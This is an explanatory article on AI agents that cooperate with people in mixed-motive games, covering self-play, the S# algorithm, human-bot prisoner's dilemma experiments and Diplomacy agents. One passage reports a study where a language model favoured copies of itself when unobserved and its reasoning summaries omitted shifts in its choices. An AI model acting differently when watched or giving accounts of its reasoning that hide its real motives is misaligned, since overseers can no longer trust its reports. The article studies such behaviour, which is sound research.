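# AI systems that cooperate with people and adapt to their tastes and goals in mixed-motive games

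## Mixed-motive games and three ways of adapting to a partner

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict, so a player can gain by cooperating or by exploiting others. Haggling over a used car is an example, because the buyer and seller both want a deal but want different prices. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built agents, programs that choose their own actions, to play such games with people. The games range from two-player dilemmas repeated over many rounds to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals. Language models now play these games too.

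An agent that plays only to win may score well in these games and still be a partner people don't want. A better partner adapts to the people it plays with, which it can do in three ways. It can fit the habits that people in general bring to the game, predict what a particular person will do next, or treat that person's goals as worth serving in their own right. An agent can do the first two without any concern for the person's goals, and its behavior can still look much like that of an agent that does care about them.

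### Zero-sum, common-payoff and mixed-motive games

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Chess and heads-up (two-player) poker are the standard examples, and two children dividing the last slice of cake is another. In a common-payoff game, all players share one score. For example, two people carrying a sofa down a staircase succeed or fail together.

Mixed-motive games lie between fully cooperative and fully competitive games. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of footballers who earn a bonus for each goal they score. They all want the team to win, but each also wants to be the one who shoots. The bonus is still roughly aligned with the team's aim. In a social dilemma, a harsher kind of mixed-motive game, private incentives work against the group. For example, each boat on a fishing ground does best by catching more, but when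 they all do, the fish stock collapses.

Most situations in life fall between pure conflict and pure common interest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of the simplest possible games, which have two players and two actions each. There are 144 such games when they are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. A third player nearly always adds more common interest, because two players can side against the other. AI research had nonetheless concentrated on pure conflict. By the paper's count, 10 to 15 per cent of the citations on multi-agent topics in machine-learning papers were to work on conflict games, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

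In a small example game, an agent and a person each pick A or B in repeated rounds. The table gives the agent's points first and the person's second.

| | Person picks A | Person picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent picks B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both players want to match, but they prefer different options. Suppose the agent picks A every time while the person, hoping for a fair split, alternates between A and B. They match in half the rounds, so the agent averages 1.5 points per round and the person 0.5. If they had taken turns, both picking A in one round and B in the next, each would have averaged 2. The agent's stubbornness leaves both players worse off, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. The agent does better by always picking A than by taking turns only if the person picks A in more than two-thirds of the rounds.

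### Policies, self-play and behavioural cloning

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action. "Always A", "toss a coin" and "pick whichever option we did not match on last time" are all policies. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as a function from the state of the game to a probability distribution over the player's actions. Each player looks for the policy with the highest expected reward given everyone else's policies. Because the reward depends on those other policies, a policy can be excellent with one partner and useless with another.

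Self-play trains an agent without human examples by having it play against or alongside copies of itself. The agent starts with more or less random moves, becomes more likely to repeat moves that led to high scores, and then plays a copy that has improved by the same amount. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, reached superhuman strength this way.

Behavioural cloning instead trains a model to imitate the actions in records of human play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, describe it as an ordinary classification task. Given a situation, the model assigns a probability to each possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. A policy cloned from people who took turns in the A/B game would take turns too, without any representation of why. Cloned policies also tend to play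 worse than the people they imitate, as has often happened in chess, Go and Diplomacy.

### What self-play guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a policy that secures the best possible result against the strongest possible opponent. If the game favours neither side, a player with such a policy cannot lose on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy is to choose each move with probability one third.

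Self-play can find policies of this kind because a copy of the agent learns to exploit the agent's weaknesses. If the agent plays rock too often, the copy learns to answer with paper, the agent starts to lose points, and training removes the habit. Crude versions of the method can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back again. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that simple self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, but can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker. More careful algorithms deal with the cycling, some by averaging the policy over all of training. With these algorithms, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and a large enough model.

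The guarantee depends on the other player's mistakes never hurting the agent, which is true only in zero-sum games. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent expects the human to choose well and leave it with 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the tree with a shared score, the agent expects 8 points, but the human makes the same kind of mistake and the agent gets 1, the worst result available.

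Zero-sum solutions are also interchangeable. If two agents trained separately each play their own optimal policy, neither could do better by switching. This is not true of the A/B game. One run of self-play may settle on A in every round and another on B, and in both cases the two copies together earn 4 points a round, the most the game offers. But an agent from the first run and one from the second never match. The same can happen when an agent plays with a person, because the person did not learn the game alongside it.

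People can also refuse a split of 3 to 1 that they find insulting by picking B, which leaves the agent with nothing. An agent whose copies have all settled on A has no experience of refusal. It could fall back on a worst-case policy of picking A at random in a quarter of rounds and B in the rest, which secures an average of 0.75 points whatever the person does. But that is much less than the 2 points on offer, and the policy treats a potential partner as an enemy who would give up points to harm the agent.

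More computing power does not solve this. A rich game may have any number of workable conventions, and people use only a few of them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues give language as the clearest example, since agents left to invent their own signals would almost certainly not arrive at English. A self-play agent that was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy did badly when it played among several humans.

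Self-play can still work with people without the guarantee. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on a bargaining game. Two players, each with private values for the items, divide books, hats and balls, and both score zero unless their claims are compatible. After self-play, the model's average score with human partners rose from 0.8 to 4.9 out of 10. When both players were rewarded for the combined total, it rose from 4.6 to 11.6 out of 19. Much of the gain came from following the rules and reaching any valid agreement, and the training did not appear to teach negotiating tactics. GPT-3.5 had learned from an enormous amount of human text before its first game, which probably kept its conventions close enough to human ones to work.

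### Three ways of adapting

Human-compatible play fits the conventions and expectations people bring to the game. If most people in the A/B game take turns, starting with the option that favours the other player, a human-compatible agent does so too, without needing to know anything about its individual partner. Driving also has such conventions. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that coped well with other automated vehicles but struggled with human drivers who inched forward at intersections.

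None of this requires goodwill. An agent that maximizes only its own points should still take turns with people who insist on it, because taking turns earns it 2 points rather than 1.5.

Partner modelling is predicting what a particular other player will do or wants, for any purpose. Suppose the agent learns that this person alternates no matter what. Its best reply is to alternate in step, and both players gain. Suppose it learns instead that the person gives up after two failed rounds and picks A from then on. Over twenty rounds, an agent that holds out on A scores nothing in the first two and 3 points in each of the other eighteen. It ends with 54 points and the person with 18, whereas taking turns would have given each of them 40. In both cases the agent used its prediction to maximise its own score, which helped the person in the first case and exploited them in the second. Cicero, an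 agent that negotiated with people in Diplomacy, likewise looked among the moves its partner was likely to make for the one worth most to Cicero.

An other-regarding objective is a training objective that counts another player's goals as worth serving, and not only as a means to the agent's own score. To see what it adds, take the person who has yielded and now always picks A. The scoreboard shows 3 and 1. But this person dislikes inequality, and loses half a point of satisfaction for every point of difference. The real benefit is

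1 − 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 0,

exactly what the person would have had if the two had never matched at all.

The arithmetic follows a formula from behavioural economics that subtracts two penalties from a player's payoff, one for being behind and one for being ahead, each with its own weight. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) built this formula into the rewards of artificial agents. Here it describes the person. If the person disliked inequality even slightly more, they would do better to pick B and spoil the round, and even a selfish agent would have reason to share.

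If the agent maximises its own score plus *w* times the person's benefit, holding out on A is worth 3 + *w* × 0 = 3. Taking turns gives each player 2 on average, so it is worth 2 + 2*w*, which is more than 3 when *w* is greater than one half. At *w* = 0 the agent keeps picking A, however well it understands the person or fits human habits.

This result assumes that the person judges inequality by averages over many rounds. Someone who resents being behind in any single round gets less out of taking turns, so *w* must exceed two thirds. If being ahead bothers them just as much, the threshold rises to 1. Hughes and colleagues faced a similar problem because players in their games earned rewards at different times. They compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

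How the agent measures the person's benefit matters even more. Weighted sums of this kind are common. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives one weight to an agent's own reward and another to the reward of others, and Liao and colleagues turned their bargaining game from rivalry into full cooperation by moving a single weight on the partner's points from −1 to 1. But points don't measure satisfaction. If the agent adds up points alone, holding out on A is worth 3 + *w* and taking turns is worth 2 + 2*w*. Even at *w* = 1, when both players count equally, both options are worth 4, so the agent would have no reason to stop holding out.

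Another measure, which *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) calls altruistic regret, has a similar limitation when applied to points. It measures how far the partner's payoff falls below what they would get in the efficient, stable outcome that is worst for them. In the A/B game, that outcome is a match on A, worth 1 point to the person. By this measure, the alternating person loses half a point a round and the yielding person loses nothing. An objective meant to serve someone therefore needs a model of what that person values, which points may not reflect. Partner modelling does not require an other-regarding objective.

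Watching an agent take turns isn't enough to tell which of these is the reason. One way to find out is to change the incentives. Suppose the agent learns that the person will accept A from now on. An agent that was sharing only to avoid refusals will go back to A, while one with a large enough *w* will keep taking turns.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) applied this kind of test to current language models in a simulated world where a model earns credits to pay for its own upkeep. The model chose between packages that paid different amounts to itself and to another model, and in some runs the prompt said that future partners would see its choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits when its choices were public, which points to concern for reputation, though it also valued the credits of close copies as much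 as its own when nobody would know. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 treated almost every partner's credits as equal to its own, and publicity made little difference. The models' own accounts were an unreliable guide to their behaviour, since several of the shifts in GPT-5.6 Sol's choices hardly appeared in its reasoning summaries.

We can learn more from these results about method than about how the models would treat a person. All the partners were AI systems, the setting was plainly artificial, and Perrault and Wilder stress that changing the framing can alter the behaviour dramatically. The interpretation also assumes that publicity changes only what the model stands to gain, not its regard for its partner.

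### Three meanings of generalisation

Generalisation means applying a skill to partners, situations or tasks that were absent from training. Researchers use the word for all three, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) separates the rules of an environment from the population of players in it, so that a test can vary either. Changing only the players tests generalisation to new partners. For example, an agent that has learned to take turns with people who alternate strictly might meet someone who prefers two rounds of A and then two of B, or someone who will not cooperate until the agent has given way once. The human trials of Liao and colleagues are a test of this kind, because the model played the bargaining game it had trained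 on with 60 crowdworkers who were new to it.

Changing the rules tests generalisation to new situations or games. The payoffs might become 5 and 1, a third player might join, or a negotiation might replace the A/B game. An agent that has only memorised "A, then B" has no strategy for a game with three options, but one that has learned to look for a split both sides can accept may still do well. Smith and colleagues kept some of their scenarios hidden until the final evaluation so that contestants could not tailor agents to them.

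Moving to tasks outside games is harder. Suppose the agent that shared fairly in the A/B game now helps two colleagues divide up the holiday shifts. Nobody gives it a table of payoffs, and the options are open-ended. One colleague may care about Christmas and the other about a school play in March, and either may keep quiet about it. The agent has to work out what the 3s and 1s are before it can apply any value of *w*. A high score in the A/B game is no evidence that it can do this, because the game supplied those numbers.

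## Repeated two-player games: an algorithm that learned to cooperate with people

In the A/B game, two players only had to match. The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in research on cooperation, adds a temptation to cheat. Each player either cooperates or defects. In a common version, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, but if only one player defects, that player earns 5 and the other nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. But over many rounds the other player can retaliate, and a pair that settles into cooperation earns three times as much as one that settles into defection.

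In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built an algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp") to reach such arrangements with people in many different games. They first compared 25 existing algorithms across the 144 two-player, two-action games, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Generous tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move but forgives some defections, did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently elsewhere. Regret minimisation, the central method of champion poker programs, did poorly, which fits the earlier point that success in zero-sum games does not guarantee success in other games.

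An algorithm called S++, which Crandall published in 2014, ranked first or second on all six measures of performance at every match length. But when S++ played four games with human partners, they reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues suspected that this was because the players could not talk to each other. S# is S++ with the ability to send and respond to messages.

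### From payoffs to a list of strategies

S# needs no records of human play. It starts from a description of the game and computes a set of candidate strategies, which Crandall and colleagues call experts. Most of them come from a search for bargains that the two players might strike. For each possible outcome, the algorithm calculates

value = ω × own payoff + (1 − ω) × partner's payoff,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, and finds the joint plan with the highest value. It then repeats the search with other weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, a weight of 0.5 leads to mutual cooperation, because 3 points each gives a value of 3 and a split of 5 and 0 gives only 2.5. A weight of 0.9 leads to the outcome in which S# defects and the partner cooperates, and a weight of 0.1 leads to the reverse. The algorithm adds further bargains by alternating between two of these outcomes.

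| What the pair does | S# averages | Partner averages |
|---|---|---|
| S# always defects, partner always cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Alternate between the row above and mutual cooperation | 4 | 1.5 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Take turns defecting | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Alternate between mutual cooperation and the row below | 1.5 | 4 |
| S# always cooperates, partner always defects | 0 | 5 |

S# keeps five bargains, chosen to range from fair to lopsided, and turns each into two strategies. One plays S#'s side of the bargain on the assumption that the partner will play the other side. The other, a trigger strategy, also punishes a partner who deviates, until the partner has lost more than it gained by deviating. Suppose the bargain is mutual cooperation, which earns each player 3 points a round, and the partner defects once and earns 5. S# then defects, which holds the partner to 1 point a round.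 After one round of punishment the partner has 6 points, the same as it would have earned from two rounds of cooperation. After two rounds of punishment it has 7 points instead of 9, and the punishment ends.

Three more strategies bring the total to 13. They include one that secures the best worst-case payoff and one that learns how the partner behaves and works out the most profitable reply.

S# uses the weighted sum only to list the available bargains, and chooses among them by its own payoff. The sum is therefore not an other-regarding objective like the one in the previous section, although it counts the partner's points.

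### The aspiration level

To choose, S# keeps an aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It also calculates each strategy's potential, the most that the strategy could be expected to earn per round. It sets aside every strategy whose potential is below α, picks one of the rest and plays it for *m* rounds. Then it updates the aspiration level:

new α = λ^*m* × old α + (1 − λ^*m*) × *R*,

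where *R* is the average payoff over those *m* rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level moves. The table below uses an illustrative value of 0.8 for λ^*m* and starts from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The pair defects throughout the first two blocks of rounds and cooperates throughout the next two.

| Block of rounds | α before | Average payoff *R* | α after |
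|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 3 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 2.42 | 3 | 2.54 |

S# initially excludes a strategy with a potential of 2.5, such as taking turns defecting. It makes the strategy available after two bad blocks and excludes it again after two good ones. S# thus lowers its demands when a partner resists and raises them when things go well.

A strategy that demands 4 points for S# and leaves 1.5 for the partner stays eligible throughout, because its potential never falls below α. S++ tried lopsided bargains in simulated games of Chicken, where each player can hold firm or give way. It at first tried to bully a copy of itself and switched to fair strategies when that failed. Against a weaker learning algorithm it kept bullying, and the weaker algorithm learned to accept the smaller share. Cooperation with S# therefore depends partly on the partner's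 willingness to refuse a bad deal.

### How the messages work

Cheap talk means messages that don't directly change the payoffs and bind no one. A player can promise to cooperate and then defect in the same round. Talk helps only if the partner has some reason to think the messages predict what will happen. S# gives its partner a reason by tying each message to the strategy it is using.

Every strategy has its own chart of states and events, with a set phrase for each event. Under a trigger strategy, S# opens by proposing the bargain and threatening to punish a partner who breaks it. If the partner complies, S# sends praise. If the partner defects and profits from it, S# announces a punishment, sends gloating messages while carrying it out, then sends a message of forgiveness and renews the proposal. Events such as "the partner defected" or "the punishment is complete" occur in any repeated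 game, so the same charts work in games with quite different payoffs.

The menu had 19 phrases, and people in the experiments had to use it too. MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* (2017) gives "Do as I say, or I'll punish you" and "Give me another chance" as examples. Players could also propose a plan for the coming rounds. Both players sent their messages at the start of a round, before seeing each other's, and then chose their moves.

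When a partner proposes a plan, S# chooses among the strategies that both fit the plan and meet its aspiration level. If there are none, it ignores the proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, it considers an offer of mutual cooperation whenever α is 3 or less. A dishonest partner could exploit this by offering cooperation every round and then defecting, so S# gives less attention to proposals from a partner who fails to follow through. It also stops sending messages when a partner repeatedly ignores its own proposals.

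### What happened with people

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which 220 participants played 472 repeated games. In the final study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a game called Alternator through a computer interface that hid whether the partner was a person or S#. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) lists a set of payoffs for Alternator in which the best outcomes give one player 100 and the other 40. As in the A/B game, the fair solution is to take turns, which earns each player 70 on average.

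"Cooperation" has no obvious meaning in some of these games, so Crandall and colleagues defined it as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, this solution is mutual cooperation.

Pairs of people seldom settled into cooperation without talk, and the same was true when a person played with S#. Talk doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair. Without talk, two copies of S# cooperated about as often as the other pairs did with talk, and when they could talk, they cooperated far more consistently.

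People rated S# and human partners similarly for intelligence, clear intentions and useful messages, and the study found no difference in how often they judged each to be human. This was even though S# sent more threats and more messages that the researchers classed as hateful, while people sent more praise.

### Talk and keeping one's word

The doubling shows the combined effect of talk on people and S#, but it does not distinguish the effect of S# sending messages from that of S# responding to them. A separate experiment gives some idea of what sending messages could do alone. It used the Block Game, in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and the value of a player's set determines the score. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), a preprint, describes a fair but wasteful way to play that gives each player 18 points. If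 the players instead take turns getting the better set, one scores 40 and the other 10 in each round, for an average of 25. An early version of S# that could send messages but not respond to them earned substantially more with human partners when it was allowed to send them.

Two copies of S# cooperated much more than two people did, even though both pairs could choose from the same set of phrases. Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap to a sizable portion of participants breaking some of their verbal commitments, and to many defecting after a run of mutual cooperation, which nearly always lost them points. S# typically did what it had proposed, because its proposals came from the strategy it was about to play. It also tended to keep cooperating once the pair had started.

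The researchers then estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if every person had kept their commitments and continued cooperating once cooperation was established. The estimate held all other behaviour fixed, though real players would probably have reacted to a more reliable partner. It also covers only pairs of people. Nobody in the study played against a version of S# that talked but broke its promises, so the results don't show how much of people's cooperation with S# depended on its honesty.

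Oudah and colleagues varied what an algorithm said separately from what it did. They paired each of two ways of choosing moves, the one in S# and a more lenient one called EEE, with four styles of talk. In one style, the algorithm followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, with praise and no criticism. In another, it belittled its partner and took credit for good results. In the third it stated facts without emotion, and in the fourth it sent no messages. Ninety-six people in Abu Dhabi each played four games, one with each style, and did not know whether their partner was a person or a program.

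As well as recording points, the researchers asked participants whether they would play with the same partner again, which partner was their favourite, and how likable, trustworthy or vengeful each one seemed. The most successful algorithm learned an effective strategy quickly, followed Carnegie's principles and explained what it was doing. Algorithms that lacked any of these traits did worse. The original S#'s threats and gloating may have helped it win cooperation, but they are a poor way to make people want to play again.

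*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020) notes that when S# could not speak, it cooperated much better with machines like itself than with people. The paper studied a sharing game in which players can cooperate in a fair, low-risk way or in a more rewarding way that exposes each of them to greater risk. A silent machine can signal which of these it is aiming for only through its moves.

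The evidence for generalisation is also uneven. S++ had performed well across all 144 simple games, but only with other algorithms as partners. The studies with people covered five games, all with two players and no hidden information. S# could build strategies for an unfamiliar game without retraining, an advance in 2018, but it had the payoffs from the start and had no way to find out what a person wanted beyond the points.

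### When people know the partner is a machine

In the final S# study, people did not know whether they were playing with a person or a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether that mattered. In the experiment, 698 people recruited online played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++, the version that cannot talk. About half were told the truth about their partner, and the rest were given false information.

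| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

Overall, people cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans. Cooperation between people declined as the game went on, while S++ kept its partners' cooperation roughly constant. But people cooperated less when they thought they were playing with a bot, whether or not they were. Truthfully telling people that their partner was a bot reduced their cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage over human partners. By the end of the game, people cooperated with the disclosed bot as often as with human partners, but only because cooperation between people had fallen.

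Labelling a partner as a bot or a human made no clear difference to cooperation in the first round. In rounds two and three, people cooperated less with a supposed bot even when its previous moves had been the same as a supposed human's. Good behaviour over the following rounds did not remove the gap. Another 190 people were told that their partner was a bot and that people tend to do better if they treat it as a human, but they behaved essentially like those who had not read this advice.

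The aspiration level of S++ started at 3 and fell over the game when it played with people, and fell further when they knew it was a bot. A lower level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. People's initial reluctance to cooperate may therefore have reduced its efforts to cooperate, which would give them further reason to hold back.

Hiding the machine's identity would avoid the penalty, but it raises an ethical problem that the researchers discuss at length. A machine cannot ask a particular person for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy that allowed the deception.

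The experiment also leaves out the main feature of S#, its messages. S++ sent none, so the result doesn't show how people would treat a known machine that could make proposals and keep them. Later work with language models suggests that the penalty is not fixed. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that agents built on such models can overcome it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played a prisoner's dilemma with a model that chatted with them, and cooperation started near the level between people.

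### Distrust or exploitation

A person might defect against a machine because they expect it to defect and want to avoid getting nothing, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to earn 5 points instead of 3 at its expense. Either reason can produce the same low cooperation rate, so experimenters have to ask people what they expect.

The second pattern was named "algorithm exploitation" in experiments published in 2021. People expected artificial agents to be about as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with the agents. This helps explain why advice might fail. Telling people that a bot responds well to cooperation helps if they distrust it, but if they want to exploit it, the advice may only confirm that doing so is easy.

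Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, looked for the reasons in a laboratory experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Spain. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma both once and over a fixed number of rounds. The artificial agent acted on behalf of a human. The researchers also took account of players' emotions, personal characteristics and beliefs. Accounting for beliefs allows an experiment of this kind to separate distrust from exploitation.

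The tendency to exploit machines is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared people in the United States and Japan in two games that set self-interest against mutual benefit. The American participants cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated the two equally. After exploiting a cooperative partner, the Japanese participants also felt the same whether the partner was human or artificial, while the Americans felt differently. This suggests that guilt plays a part in the difference, and that cooperation rates measured in one country may not hold in another.

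An agent needs different remedies for exploitation and distrust. Cooperating reliably can reassure a wary partner, but it also makes the agent a safer target for an exploitative one. S# deals with exploitative partners through trigger strategies that make defection unprofitable. People also lied to Cicero, the Diplomacy agent, so being able to hold a fuller conversation does not remove the problem.

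### Machines that mirror their partners

Cooperation is harder in groups because a player often cannot punish one defector without hurting everyone else. Researchers study this with the public goods game. Suppose each of four players has one token to keep or put into a shared pot, and the pot is doubled and split equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 2 tokens. But each contribution returns only half a token to its contributor, so each player gains by keeping their token.

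In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one bot in each group, and told some groups that the bot was human and others that it was an AI. They concluded that cooperation depended on how group members behaved, not on whether they were human or AI. This is in some tension with the disclosure experiment. One possible reason is that the bot was only one of each person's three partners, so exploiting it also meant exploiting two people.

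A simulation from Michigan State University tested which kind of machine behaviour would help a group most. Hintze and Adami (2024) first described the work in a preprint, *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, and Kish (2026), in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, announced its publication in the journal *npj Complexity*. The study had no human subjects, and the "human players" in the university's account were simulated.

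Hintze and Adami compared three arrangements. In the first, the artificial agents always cooperated, but this was not enough to make the simulated players cooperate. In the second, the players controlled how cooperative the agents were, which backfired, according to The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*. Cooperation improved only in the third, where the agents copied the players' behaviour.

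The four-player example shows why copying can work. An agent that always contributes gives a player the same benefit whether or not that player contributes, so holding back remains the better choice. But if two of the other three players are agents that copy whatever this player does, contributing one token brings three into the pot. The player gets 1.5 back, which makes contributing profitable even for someone purely selfish.

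S# creates a similar incentive with its trigger strategies, but the simulation doesn't show whether people would respond as the simulated players did. A person would have to notice that the agents were copying them, which may be hard when several players change their behaviour at once. Some people might also resent the copying, or try to work out when the agents would stop.

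## Diplomacy without talk: keeping learned play close to human play

Unlike the public goods game, Diplomacy lets players pick both their targets and their allies. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. Only one can win outright, but a player has almost no chance of winning without help from others.

### The rules that matter

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of armies and fleets. Capturing centres lets a player build more units, and a player who holds 18 centres, a majority, wins. Every turn, each player writes an order for each of their units. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can carry armies across water. Players reveal their orders at the same time, so nobody can see a neighbour's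 orders before writing their own.

All units are equally strong, so a single unit cannot push out another. It needs the support of a second unit, which may belong to a different player. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and Italy has one in Tyrolia. Both provinces border Munich, where Germany has one army. If France orders a move to Munich and Italy orders support for that move, they attack with a strength of two against one, and the German army has to retreat. If both order a move to Munich, neither gets in. If each supports an attack that the other doesn't make, nothing happens. Only one of them can end up with Munich, so this is much like the A/B game, except that a third player loses the province when they succeed.

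Many games end in a draw. In the experiments below, a player's score in a draw is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66, 23 and 11 per cent. Scores always add up to 100 per cent, so seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each. This makes the game zero-sum across all seven players, but any two of them can gain at the expense of the rest, so the guarantee that self-play offers in two-player zero-sum games does not apply.

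In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. In the variant this section covers, known as no-press or Gunboat Diplomacy, players cannot send messages, so they communicate through their orders. For example, supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking has no effect on the board, but an experienced player may read it as an offer of friendship.

### Superhuman against one player, out of step with six

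A unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player can have up to 17 units, so there are often more than 10²⁰ ways to play a turn. Early agents dealt with this by learning from people. *No-Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, a neural network that imitated human players. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021) combined imitation with a search one turn ahead to build SearchBot, which ranked in the top 2 per cent of human players in anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website.

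In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, only by self-play, without any human games. On each turn of a practice game, one neural network proposed plausible orders for every player and another estimated how good the resulting positions would be. An algorithm then looked for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. DORA played its part of this equilibrium, and training adjusted both networks to match the result. DORA also tried small changes to the orders it already favoured, to find good orders that the first network would have missed.

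The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. Over 26 games with top human players of this version, it won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, which is considered the harder side. Its overall average was 78 per cent after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. But DORA had not found the unbeatable policy that exists in theory. A program trained to exploit its weaknesses beat it about 90 per cent of the time.

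With seven players, DORA's score depended heavily on the company. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another:

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | Original DORA | 3.2% |

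DORA did well against the weak DipNet but fell below the par score of 14.3 per cent against SearchBot. DORA was not simply a weak player, because SearchBot did far worse when it played alone against six DORAs. DORA also did badly among agents trained by the same method from a different random start.

Separate runs of self-play can settle on incompatible conventions, as in the A/B game. In the attack on Munich, either France or Italy could move in, but the move and the order supporting it have to match exactly. A whole game contains many such choices.

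All the opponents in these seven-player tests were programs. Three Diplomacy experts later reviewed games that DORA had played with people, and two of them also noticed that it failed to allow for resentment. One said that in one game DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. The other said that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. An agent that trains against copies of itself would encounter little spite if those copies are trained only to maximise their scores.

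Starting self-play from networks trained on human games helped a great deal. An agent built this way scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots. But training still pulled it away from human play. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested how often agents' most likely orders matched those of real players. This agent's orders matched 37.8 per cent of the time and DORA's 29.1 per cent, which the researchers considered poor.

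### piKL: a penalty for leaving human habits

Jacob and colleagues wanted an agent that could both plan and predict people. Behavioural cloning predicts human orders well but plays weakly. Searching for the best orders produces stronger play, but with it a poorer model of what people do. Their algorithm, piKL, assumes that every player, including the agent's opponents, is looking for a policy π that maximises

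expected value of π − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

Here τ is the anchor policy, cloned from human games, and λ sets how much it costs to depart from it. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = sum over all actions *a* of π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It becomes large when π often chooses actions that people almost never choose.

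The policy that best balances the two aims has a simple form. In the version that Bakhtin and colleagues used in Cicero, where the anchor also took account of the players' conversations, the update is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected value of action *a* given what the other players are likely to do. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the algorithm works out the right-hand side for each action and then scales the results to add up to 1.

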